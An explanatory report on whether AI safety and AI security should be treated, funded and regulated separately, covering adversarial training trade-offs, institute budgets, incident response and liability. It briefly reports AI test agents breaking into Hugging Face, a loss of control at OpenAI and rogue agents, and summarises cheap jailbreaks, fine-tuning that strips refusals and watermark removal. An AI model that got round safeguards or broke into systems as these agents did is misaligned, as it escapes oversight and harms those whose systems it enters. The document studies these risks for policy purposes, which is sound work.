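- **Waterbirds:** All ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models suffered more than ordinary models when land birds appeared over water and water birds over land.

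On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the adversarially trained models did about as well as their ordinary accuracy would suggest. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to noise and blur damaging the object and the background alike, which leaves the background as good a clue as before. This doesn't contradict the loss in fog that Yin and colleagues measured, because the overall score can stay steady when gains on noise offset losses on fog.

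The trade-off can also run in the other direction. In an artificial experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures in five of the classes slightly red and most of those in the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the model was under attack, provided the tint still matched in the test. Removing such a clue to help a model cope with new conditions might therefore make small attacks easier. The experiment is too artificial to base a gate on, but it does refute the idea that spurious clues always help attackers.

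Attackers can also exploit clues other than backgrounds and tints. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied may be quite different from these. A model could stop using the faint patterns, become harder to attack, and rely instead on background features such as the road.

### When the trade-off reverses

Wang and colleagues showed in January 2026 that training against attacks can sometimes make a model rely less on spurious features. They trained a simple classifier on simulated data with one core and one spurious feature, used it to find the most damaging small changes to the data, and trained a second classifier on the changed data. They tested both on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the right answer.

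With ℓ∞ changes, the second classifier often did better when the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the answer. When the correlation was very strong, it did better only if the core feature was easier to tell apart than the spurious one. With ℓ₂ changes, it did not consistently do better.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that, averaged over the training pictures, the truck's shape gives a signal of strength 2 and the background one of 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack can weaken both by the same amount, say 0.1, which is 5% of the shape's signal and 25% of the background's. Training on the attacked pictures therefore tends to make the model rely more on the shape. If the background's signal were 4, it would lose only 2.5%, and training would tend to make the model rely more on the background. An ℓ₂ attack puts most of its change into the features the model already uses heavily, so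 a weak background signal is largely unaffected.

This fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on a spurious feature when that feature has the larger scale. The trade-off is therefore a tendency that depends on the data. The new results come from simulated data with two features. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to measure how easily a model can separate the features in real photographs, so the base would have to train the camera both ways and test it on trucks in front of unfamiliar backgrounds.

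### Chatbots in ordinary use and under attack

The language model safeguards most people encounter are refusals and filters. Qi and colleagues point out that developers usually build refusals by reducing average risk, which means collecting many harmful requests that users might make and training the model to be less likely to answer them. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. These measures reduce accidental harm, but they have been much less successful against jailbreaks, because a determined person who gets a refusal will try something else.

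Some attacks on the models of 2024 were very cheap. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that, on a standard set of harmful requests, one automated attack took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents' worth of queries to find a successful jailbreak. Newer models may cost far more to attack. But a developer who had tested only plain requests would not have known how cheaply the model could be jailbroken.

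Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard that fails under attack can still be useful. They want evaluators to judge the same safeguard separately for ordinary use and for attack, and they cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's defeated defence to show why. For example, a refusal that stops a curious teenager is useful even if it wouldn't stop an expert.

Fine-tuning allows a fairly direct comparison between accidents and attacks. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on deliberately harmful examples produced roughly three to four times as many of the worst answers as training on harmless ones. This ratio isn't fixed, since Guo, Chen and colleagues found that harmless examples alone could remove most of a model's refusals.

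Comparisons between accident rates and attack rates are easy to misread because the two often measure different things. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 ordinary conversations with its chatbot and finds two harmful answers, a rate of 0.02%. It then hires people to attack the chatbot, gives them 100 forbidden requests and lets them try each as often as they like. If they succeed with 60, the attack rate is 60%. The first rate is a share of all conversations, most of which had nothing to do with harm, while the second is a share of forbidden requests that people spent hours trying to get answered. The attack rate may also rise if the attackers get another week, which would have no effect on the 0.02%. A fair comparison requires testing the same harmful requests twice, first asked plainly and then with an attack, and reporting how much time and access the attackers had.

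Watermarks show the same difference, though they don't involve refusals. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets software recognise text or pictures as AI-generated. If nobody tries to remove it, it can help people avoid mistaking a machine's work for a person's. But any AI-generated text can be reworded to keep its meaning without the mark, so a sufficiently informed attacker can get round it. Qi and colleagues worry that lawmakers will write rules suited to honest users and expect those rules to stop deliberate deception too.

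### Estimating accidents and refuting security claims

Testers can estimate an accident rate from a representative sample. If a camera misses each truck independently with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n trucks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A test with 3,000 trucks and no misses is therefore good evidence that the camera misses fewer than one truck in 1,000.

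The sample has to be representative. Results from three thousand trucks in July give the base almost no information about performance in November fog. Rare accidents are also hard to rule out, since showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without one. But the base can describe the conditions it expects and collect more examples to narrow the uncertainty, and last year's results remain useful as long as the conditions stay much the same.

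A security claim, by contrast, is that no attacker with certain abilities can make the camera miss a truck. A single successful attack within those abilities refutes it, however many trucks the camera has already caught. Qi and colleagues write in their account of security research that one adaptive attack that gets past a defence is often enough to discredit it. Testers have to know how the defence works and design attacks specifically against it, because stopping last year's attacks doesn't show that the defence can stop new ones.

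Success against attackers is harder to establish. If five skilled teams fail to fool the camera, a sixth may still succeed, and nobody can calculate the chance as they could for the 3,000 trucks, because attackers aren't a random sample. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the answer, but a proof about tiny changes to pixels doesn't cover larger changes made with paint. Qi and colleagues note that one such method, randomised smoothing, also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

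One successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can defeat a defence, but the defence may still be useful. A lock that takes a burglar an hour to pick is better than one that takes a minute, particularly if a guard walks past every half hour. Similarly, a safeguard that raised the cost of a jailbreak from three cents to 10,000 dollars would deter many people, even though it could still be defeated. Attack tests are more useful when they report the time, money, skill and access that the successful attack needed.

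### Keeping the attacker away from the model

A model that would fail under attack can still be safe to use if attackers can't reach it. Vandenburgh made this point about the hospital that controls who can add X-rays to its records. Such controls may cost less than adversarial training, and they don't affect the model's accuracy.

The argument fails for inputs that nobody can secure. Vandenburgh's examples are face recognition and bot detection on social media, where users and bot operators have reasons to invent increasingly sophisticated attacks. A public chatbot has the same problem because it is meant to accept text from strangers. Even the hospital is protected only while its access controls hold. Vandenburgh imagines someone hacking its records so that a healthy patient's X-ray looks exactly like a sick patient's. The model would then receive an image with no sign of tampering.

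Limiting access can also mean limiting how often an attacker can query the model. Yin and colleagues note that methods for finding very small adversarial changes can need thousands of queries, so a service that cuts off suspicious users after a few dozen could stop some of these attacks. But they also found fixed patterns that reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy to below 10% while leaving the objects recognisable to people. These patterns required no series of queries, so a query limit wouldn't stop an attacker who already had one that worked.

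Restricting access does not prevent accidents. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. It might do well in a hospital with almost no SARS cases and badly in one with many, and restricting access to the records wouldn't help either hospital. Access restrictions also wouldn't keep the fog from reaching the camera.

The table groups the measures by their effects in these experiments and arguments. A measure can appear more than once because its effect depends on the conditions.

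| Effect | Measure | Accidents and changed conditions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both | Adversarial training, where the main hazard is noise or some kinds of blur | Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 83% in Yin and colleagues' test | Helps against small changes like those used in training |
| Helps both | ℓ∞ training, where the core feature gives the stronger signal | Less reliance on the spurious feature, in Wang and colleagues' simulated data | Helps against small changes within the limit |
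| Helps one only | Adversarial logit pairing | 41% fewer changes of answer in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test | Attackers defeated it |
| Helps one only | Refusals, filters and watermarks | Reduce accidental harm or confusion | Determined attackers can get round them |
| Helps one only | Restricting access | No protection against fog or a new mix of patients | Helps if the organisation can control the inputs |
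| Helps one and harms the other | Adversarial training, where the main hazard is fog | Accuracy in fog fell from 90% to 73% in Yin and colleagues' test | Helps against small changes |
| Helps one and harms the other | Adversarial training, where backgrounds change | Larger losses for most of Moayeri and colleagues' models, especially the ℓ₂ ones | Helps against small changes |
| Helps one and harms the other | Removing a spurious clue | Should help once the clue stops matching the answer | Accuracy under attack was lower with a weaker clue, in one artificial test |

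## What does the split do to budgets?

Some measures protect against both accidents and attacks. If one office funds only safety and another funds only security, each may leave these measures to the other. It's hard to tell how often this happens. A few funders have written down how they divide the work, and two governments have removed "safety" from their AI institutes' names. But there don't seem to be any published data showing that a split changed total spending or the number of failures, so the case for and against separate budgets rests mostly on argument.

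### Two American research programmes

The clearest written division comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, in partnership with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years if they included experiments on a real system.

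NSF wanted research on how systems that use machine learning cope with extreme events, unfamiliar settings and human error, but it stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". An engineer could have applied for money to make the gate camera warn the guards about fog, but not to make it resist an attacker's paint.

The call gives no reason for this. NSF also turned away projects that only improved ordinary accuracy, so it may just have wanted to keep a small fund on its subject. According to Federal News Network, the programme was meant to apply safety principles learned from bridges and aircraft to software. Those principles deal largely with loads, wear and weather, which may be why adversaries seemed outside the programme's scope. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme and has since archived the call.

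Four years before NSF's call, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had started funding security research. DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against deliberate attacks on models. It gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences mostly worked against particular attacks. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack, tested in realistic scenarios.

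GARD's lasting product was a set of free tools. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a virtual testbed, data and software so that other researchers could evaluate their own defences. The data included pictures of physical patches, similar to the paint on the truck, that fool object detectors. DARPA's programme page, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, gives no total budget. Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its own part as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort, which is too vague to compare with NSF's $20 million.

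Qi and colleagues cite the two programmes as a sign that American funders distinguish safety from security. NSF clearly made that distinction. DARPA is a weaker example, because it called attacks on models an "acute safety challenge", using "safety" in the broad sense. GARD also came before NSF's call, so DARPA can't have created it to fill the gap there. Together, the programmes covered both natural hazards like the fog and attacks like the paint, but that could be luck as much as planning.

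DARPA's free tools may have made the division less costly. A researcher with an NSF grant to improve a camera's performance in fog could download the testbed and check whether the improved camera had become easier to fool, though the grant may not have paid for the time this took.

### The British institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would get a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

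Ministers also insisted that they had changed very little. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. If so, the institute can't have been focusing on bias before the renaming. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, nevertheless describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate that covers both safety and security.

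The institute's later work fits the OECD's description fairly well. Its first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund covered misuse and the protection of critical industries, but also oversight and control of highly capable systems. Keeping control of an AI agent that nobody has attacked is AI safety in the narrow sense. The institute therefore kept some harms that involve no adversary, such as loss of control, and left out others, such as bias, unlike NSF, which drew the line between adversaries and everything else.

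The institute's planned budget fell slightly after the rename. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which ran the institute at the time, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years to maintain its current operations. That is a 9% cut before inflation. With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 money. DSIT's figures start after the rename, so we can't tell from them whether the new name made any difference.

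In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. If that covers the same four years, the institute's average funding rises from £60 million to £90 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which calls the package AI *safety* funding, notes that concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Those incidents are a more likely cause of the increase than the institute's change of name 20 months earlier. The security label may still have helped, since the Chancellor presented the money as part of national security, but there is no way to know whether the institute would have received less under its old name.

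The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If security covered only harm that people intend, much of that unit's work would count as safety.

### The American institute

The US government renamed its AI institute without changing its budget. The AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison in either country, but it doesn't show how the institute divided the money between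 accidents and attacks in any of those years.

CAISI's remit leans towards hostile actors. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes a focus on "demonstrable risks", including whether hostile actors could use models to help develop chemical or biological weapons, or tamper with the data used to train American systems. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models for national security risks, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what a model could do for a determined criminal, but it reveals less about the mistakes ordinary users would meet, because they get the model with its safeguards on.

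The effect of the rename is uncertain here too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources familiar with the centre who said it was continuing the testing and research it had done since the Biden administration created it. The article's main complaint is that the centre lacks money and influence.

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (see Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

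Congress may raise the centre's funding. A bill that a House committee approved in 2026 would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He cited the "loss of control at OpenAI and subsequent hacking of Hugging Face", using what sounds like a safety problem, the loss of control, and what sounds like a security problem, the hacking, to argue for the same money.

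### The fear that a security label leaves out bias

Critics of the new names worry that harms that involve no adversary will lose attention and money. When Britain renamed its AI institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* warned that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports a similar objection from commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page. In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights by framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy.

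The British government said that other programmes were dealing with bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and to its work on AI assurance. This arrangement is reasonable in principle, since a team that knows about nerve agents isn't obviously the right one to examine recruitment software.

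Seventeen months later, however, the UK government broke up Kyle's old department. Its July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the AI Security Institute and AI strategy as moving to the Cabinet Office, and online safety to the culture department. It doesn't mention the fairness programme, though that work may well be continuing under one of the new departments.

A label can also mislead in the other direction, when a body drops "safety" from its name but still works on it. In May 2026, NIST took the word out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measuring AI systems. The group's original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI". NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes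 word 'safety' from its name* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six new task groups deals with bias and the limitations of generative tools. Another deals with chemical and biological security.

Some people in the industry doubt the names matter much. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that problems should not be classified under bias or content as if they were separate, but he also thought government work until then had been "largely ineffective anyway".

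The argument over scope began before the new names. Qi and colleagues describe a panel at which some speakers objected to expanded definitions of AI safety for the American institute, while others replied that it couldn't meet its safety objectives without a wider scope. If the people in charge consider bias unimportant, they can neglect it as easily under a broad "safety" budget as under a "security" one. The critics' fear is still fair, because once a minister has announced that an institute will not focus on bias, its managers have a good reason to refuse the next proposal about it.

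### The case for separate budgets

Lin and colleagues argue that clearly distinguishing AI safety from AI security helps funding agencies and philanthropic foundations set priorities and direct money to particular risks. They offer no spending data, but the argument is plausible. If a government has a single budget line called "AI risk", legislators can't see whether 5% or 95% of it goes to protection against attacks. With separate lines for safety and security, they could see the balance and debate it.

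Separate budgets also make it easier to put the right people in charge. NIST's risk management framework, as Qi and colleagues describe it, refers people working on AI safety to the practices of fields such as transport and healthcare, and those working on AI security to NIST's cybersecurity framework. A reviewer who can tell whether a hospital trial has enough patients may be unable to judge an encryption scheme. An office that judges both kinds of proposal needs both kinds of reviewer, and a small office may not be able to afford them.

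Excluding research on adversaries can also keep it from crowding out other safety research. DARPA described adversarial attacks as a rapidly proliferating field of research, with dozens of attacks and defences already proposed. NSF could make only about 18 awards in total. If it had accepted research on adversaries, a large and well-organised group of applicants might have taken many of them, leaving less money for research on problems such as fog and worn sensors. NSF never gave this as its reason for the exclusion, but the exclusion would have had that effect.

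Security work can also be crowded out. Small accidents happen every week and produce complaints, while a serious attack may not happen for years. A manager with one budget for both could keep postponing security work until it was too late, and a separate security budget would prevent that.

These are good arguments for reserving some money for each kind of work, but they hold only if both reserves exist. NSF's exclusion makes sense only if someone else funds the work it leaves out. The old American definition of force protection had the same weakness, because it left out protection from the weather and made sense only while other people were providing it.

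### A repair that neither office buys

An invented example shows how two sensible offices can reject a repair that is worth making. Suppose the base has a safety office, which counts only reductions in losses from accidents, and a security office, which counts only reductions in losses from attacks. The figures are in thousands of dollars, and a negative saving means that a measure increases losses.

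| Invented measure | Cost | Saved in accidents | Saved in attacks | Safety office | Security office | Net gain to the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the camera on muddy, foggy and painted trucks | 10 | 6 | 7 | Refuses | Refuses | 3 |
| Retrain it on small attacks only, which makes it worse in fog | 3 | −5 | 7 | Refuses | Buys | −1 |
| Add a warning that visibility is too poor to judge | 1 | 8 | 0 | Buys | Refuses | 7 |

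The repair in the top row costs 10. It would save the safety office 6 and the security office 7, so each office refuses to pay for it, which is the right decision for its own budget. But the base as a whole would save 13, so it loses 3 by not making the repair.

Separate budgets make the repair harder to fund but don't rule it out, because the offices could share the bill of 10. The safety office gains if it pays less than 6, and the security office gains if it pays less than 7, so both gain if the safety office pays between 3 and 6 and the security office pays the rest. If the safety office pays 4.5 and the security office 5.5, for example, each gains 1.5.

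But the deal could fail in several ways. Each office may hold out for the other to pay more. The whole gain is only 3, so a few weeks of meetings could use it up. The security office might also refuse to explain where its 7 comes from, because doing so would reveal how to get a truck past the camera. The safety office would then have to take the figure on trust.

The middle row shows the opposite mistake. The security office pays 3 to save 7 and considers this worthwhile, but the camera gets worse in fog, and accidents cost the base another 5. With separate budgets, an office can fund something that leaves the base worse off because the extra losses appear in another office's accounts. Adversarial training had roughly this effect on foggy pictures in experiments by Yin and colleagues.

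Both mistakes are possible, but the example can't show how common they are. To find out, someone would have to collect the repairs that real safety and security offices turned down and work out the total each would have saved. The NSF and DARPA announcements and the two governments' budgets don't include this information.

The figure of 7 is also much less reliable than the figure of 6, since past records are a poor guide to future attacks. But nobody needs an exact number to decide whether to make the shared repair. It costs 10 and saves 6 in accidents, so it is worth making if it saves more than 4 in attacks. The security staff may be able to judge whether it does, even if they can't choose between 7 and 12.

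### One office that counts only the worst attack

Suppose the commander merges the two offices and puts a security specialist in charge. The specialist judges every measure by how much it reduces the loss from the worst attack the base might face. In this invented case, that loss is 50.

The visibility warning in the bottom row now comes up for approval. It costs 1 and would prevent accidents costing 8, but it does nothing about a painter who arrives on a clear afternoon. The worst attack would cost the base 50 with or without the warning, so the specialist sees no benefit and rejects it. The base loses a net gain of 7, more than twice what it lost when two separate offices refused the shared repair.

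The specialist's rule is a sensible way to test a claim that nobody can get past a defence. But using it to decide how to spend a shared budget would rule out many useful measures, including chatbot refusals that stop only ordinary users.

A manager from the safety side could make the reverse mistake by counting only last year's recorded losses. If nobody attacked the base that year, every measure against the painter would look like a waste of money.

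Merging the budgets ends the bargaining over who pays the 10. The merged office still has to estimate the savings on accidents and on attacks separately, using different methods, before adding them up. It will probably need some of the specialists from the two old offices, and a manager who trusts both estimates.

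## What does the split do to responsibility?

If separate teams handle accidents and attacks, each may wait for proof that a failure is its job. Whether a failure is classed as an accident or an attack can also affect who is told about it and who pays for it. In the United States, a developer may owe less, or nothing, if an attacker helped to cause the harm. EU product liability law largely removes that advantage when the product was defective. Separate legal duties can still be useful, as the history of medical devices suggests, but someone has to be responsible for all of them.

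### The first night

Suppose a truck arrives at the gate on a misty evening and the guardroom gets no report. The safety team checks the weather, decides the mist was too thin to explain the failure, and suggests possible tampering. The security team replies that it investigates attacks and has seen no evidence of one. Both teams are following their job descriptions, but the camera may be missing more trucks.

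Each team's usual first step can also spoil the other's work. Safety engineers who blame the mist may retrain the model and delete the old version, which investigators would need to test whether a painted pattern had fooled it. Security staff who suspect an intruder may lock everyone out of the pictures, including the engineer who would have quickly spotted a dirty lens.

Some precautions are worth taking whatever caused the fault. Suppose missed trucks cost the base $2,000 a day on average if the fault is accidental and $20,000 a day if somebody is exploiting it. An extra guard costs $500 a day, prevents all of the accidental loss, and reduces the loss from an attacker to $12,000 a day. After wages, the guard saves $1,500 a day in the first case and $7,500 in the second. If the teams argue about the cause for two weeks before posting the guard, the base loses at least 14 × $1,500 = $21,000.

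Closing the gate is a harder decision. Suppose it costs another $3,000 a day in delayed deliveries and prevents the remaining $12,000 loss from an attacker. If p is the probability of an attacker, closing the gate is worthwhile when 12,000p > 3,000, or p > 0.25. The commander needs only a rough estimate of whether the probability is above one in four, which is much easier than a diagnosis.

A rule of shared first response would settle the main questions in advance:

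1. One named person takes charge of every unexplained failure and can give orders to both teams.
2. That person immediately orders any precaution that is worth its cost under either explanation.
3. The teams copy the pictures, the logs and the current model before anyone repairs or replaces them.
4. They limit the technical details to people who need them until both teams have looked for signs of an attack.
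5. Neither team can drop the case until the other has accepted it or both agree to close it.

*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, supports part of this. The post, which represents only its writers' views, calls for "clear escalation paths" from safety incidents to security incidents, because people often can't tell at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability. Cases also need a path back, because somebody still has to repair the camera if the security team finds no attacker. Some cases start with security. Hugging Face, for example, had to respond to its July 2026 break-in before anyone knew that the intruders were another company's test agents.

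A shared response could wear people out, though. If the camera misses 200 vehicles a year and only one miss involves an attacker, the security team will attend 199 times unnecessarily. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes a similar problem in medicine, where software has given doctors so many unnecessary warnings that some ignore them or turn them off. The base could reduce the burden by doing a short joint check of routine misses and a full response only when the weather or a known fault doesn't explain the miss.

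### What to report, and to whom

Organizations that protect AI systems also have to decide whom to tell when something goes wrong. The OECD has been developing a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the OECD post notes that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, were considering building on it. A common format would let researchers compare very different events. In one example from the post, a British traffic camera mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In another, allegedly fraudulent prompts led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of its wallet.

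For the traffic camera, a useful report explains what the camera misread, who was harmed and what the conditions were. Publishing it widely helps other operators check their own cameras and doesn't make anyone more likely to wear a confusing shirt by accident. For the trading agent, defenders also need to know how the attack worked, how difficult it was, how many people know the method and which other products have the same weakness. According to the OECD post, the common framework doesn't collect these details, so security specialists may be reluctant to adopt it.

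Face recognition illustrates the difference. A system may systematically fail to recognise people with certain features as human, which harms them without any attacker. People may also deliberately alter their features so that a home security camera can't see them. To judge how serious the second problem is, an investigator has to find out how easy the disguise is, how well known it has become, and how many cameras use the same components.

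Some of these details could help an attacker, like the gap in the nuclear plant's fence, so the right amount of secrecy depends on how many attackers already know them. Defenders lose little by warning everyone if many attackers know, but if very few do, the usual practice in cybersecurity is to keep the weakness quiet until it is fixed. Suppose 500 hospitals use a model with a flaw that two criminals have discovered. A public warning would help the hospitals take precautions, but hundreds of other criminals could also learn the method from it before the supplier had an update ready.

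Security rules don't suit every incident either. The OECD post warns that if security professionals demand detailed attack documentation for human rights or robotics incidents, they may obscure the information that matters. Someone reporting that a recruitment system rejects qualified women shouldn't have to document exploits.

The writers propose either adding security questions to the common framework or marking security incidents and handling them through a parallel process. Adding questions seems safer when the cause is unknown, because the base can file the basic facts at once and answer the rest later. A parallel process would need a "not yet known" category, or the person filling in the form would have to decide the cause before investigators have found it.

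An undecided case also needs a rule about secrecy. The base could report immediately that its camera had missed a truck, but keep the texture that seemed to cause the error secret for, say, 30 days. Without a time limit, a company could hide an embarrassing fault indefinitely by calling it a possible vulnerability.

### How the rules list the duties

Qi and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which American organisations can adopt voluntarily, treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. An organisation that follows it has a reason to check both, but the framework doesn't specify who should respond when an incident leaves nothing in the log.

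The EU's AI Act is a binding law. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and with attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned data, in another. Both sets of requirements apply to the same system. (The gate camera itself is exempt, because the Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.)

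People can still divide Article 15 wrongly. *For Policy's Sake*, an online post by a lawyer who works on AI governance at a large European company, classes the whole article as security. A compliance department that did the same might send it to the security team, and then nobody would be told to test for fog. Still, the lawyer has a good reason for wanting regulators to distinguish safety from security. Officials who treat them as the same may assume that protecting a model from hackers also ensures that it does what people intend. They may also treat adversarial testing as purely a security exercise when its purpose is to prevent injuries. The lawyer concedes that rigid categories could encourage teams to work in isolation.

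Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory note to the Act, also assigns risk reduction and cybersecurity to the same provider.

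This arrangement makes the same people responsible for separate duties. The Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a provider can't delay reporting one until it has established a motive.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explain.

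| Duty | Applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date generally doesn't have to meet the new rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities are treated differently. For years after August 2028, some hospitals could therefore use AI devices that never had to meet Article 15.

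### What happened with medical devices

Qi and colleagues give an example of a general safety duty that did not lead manufacturers to consider attackers enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required medical device manufacturers to manage risks under its quality rules, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law that requires them to adopt cybersecurity practices.

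An insulin pump shows how the omission could happen. Its engineers might carefully work out the effects of a dead battery or a blocked tube but never consider what would happen if a stranger sent the pump commands by radio. The word "risk" can include such an attack, but engineers who have spent their careers on batteries and tubes may not think of it unless a regulator asks.

The case is good evidence for writing an explicit security duty into a safety regime. It doesn't prove that the word "safety" caused the neglect, since devices were also becoming more connected and the rules may have lagged behind. It also doesn't support moving the security work to a separate organisation. The 2022 law put the new duty on the manufacturers, who already had to make their devices safe.

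### When an American court looks for someone to pay

Suppose a warehouse uses the same camera as the base, and the camera fails to detect a truck that then runs over a delivery driver. (A warehouse is a simpler example because special rules can limit lawsuits over military equipment.) If the injured man sues the supplier for negligence, he has to show that the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury.

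If fog hid the truck and the supplier never tested the camera in fog, he has a fairly straightforward argument against the supplier. If paint hid the truck, the supplier can reply that the painter was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that shifts legal responsibility away from whoever was careless earlier. On that argument, the supplier is not legally responsible for the injury, even though its untested model contributed to it.

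Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, imagine somebody who finds an elaborate jailbreak for a chatbot, connects it to social media, and uses it to bully a large number of vulnerable people. A court might treat that person as the superseding cause. The case for this is stronger the more the person has changed the system, through complicated prompts or fine-tuning. But the victims could still argue that the developer was negligent for not taking more reasonable precautions against such manipulation.

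American courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessness even when someone else's crime caused the harm. For example, they have held some landlords liable who knew about crime in a building and did little about it before an intruder attacked a tenant. By the same reasoning, a supplier who knew that people were painting trucks to fool its cameras would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the next case.

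Qi and colleagues compare two developers whose models cause harm. The first builds no guardrails and could be liable, with caveats. The second follows best practice, but users bypass its guardrails with an adversarial attack, which might break the causal link between the developer and the harm. Treating the two differently is reasonable if the second developer did all that anyone could expect. But the industry has no settled best practice for preventing such attacks, so a developer who did little can also claim to have met the standard.

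Selbst found the same uncertainty for users. He asks whether a doctor should be liable for relying on a hacked AI that has labelled a malignant mole benign. The doctor would need to know how much checking the law requires, and in 2020 it was unclear what counted as reasonable AI security. In ordinary data security, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has done more than injury lawsuits to develop the standard, by bringing cases over missing basics such as encryption and software updates. When Selbst wrote, he considered attacks on AI mainly theoretical. They no longer are, which ought to make it harder for defendants to call them unforeseeable, but that doesn't settle what checks a doctor should make.

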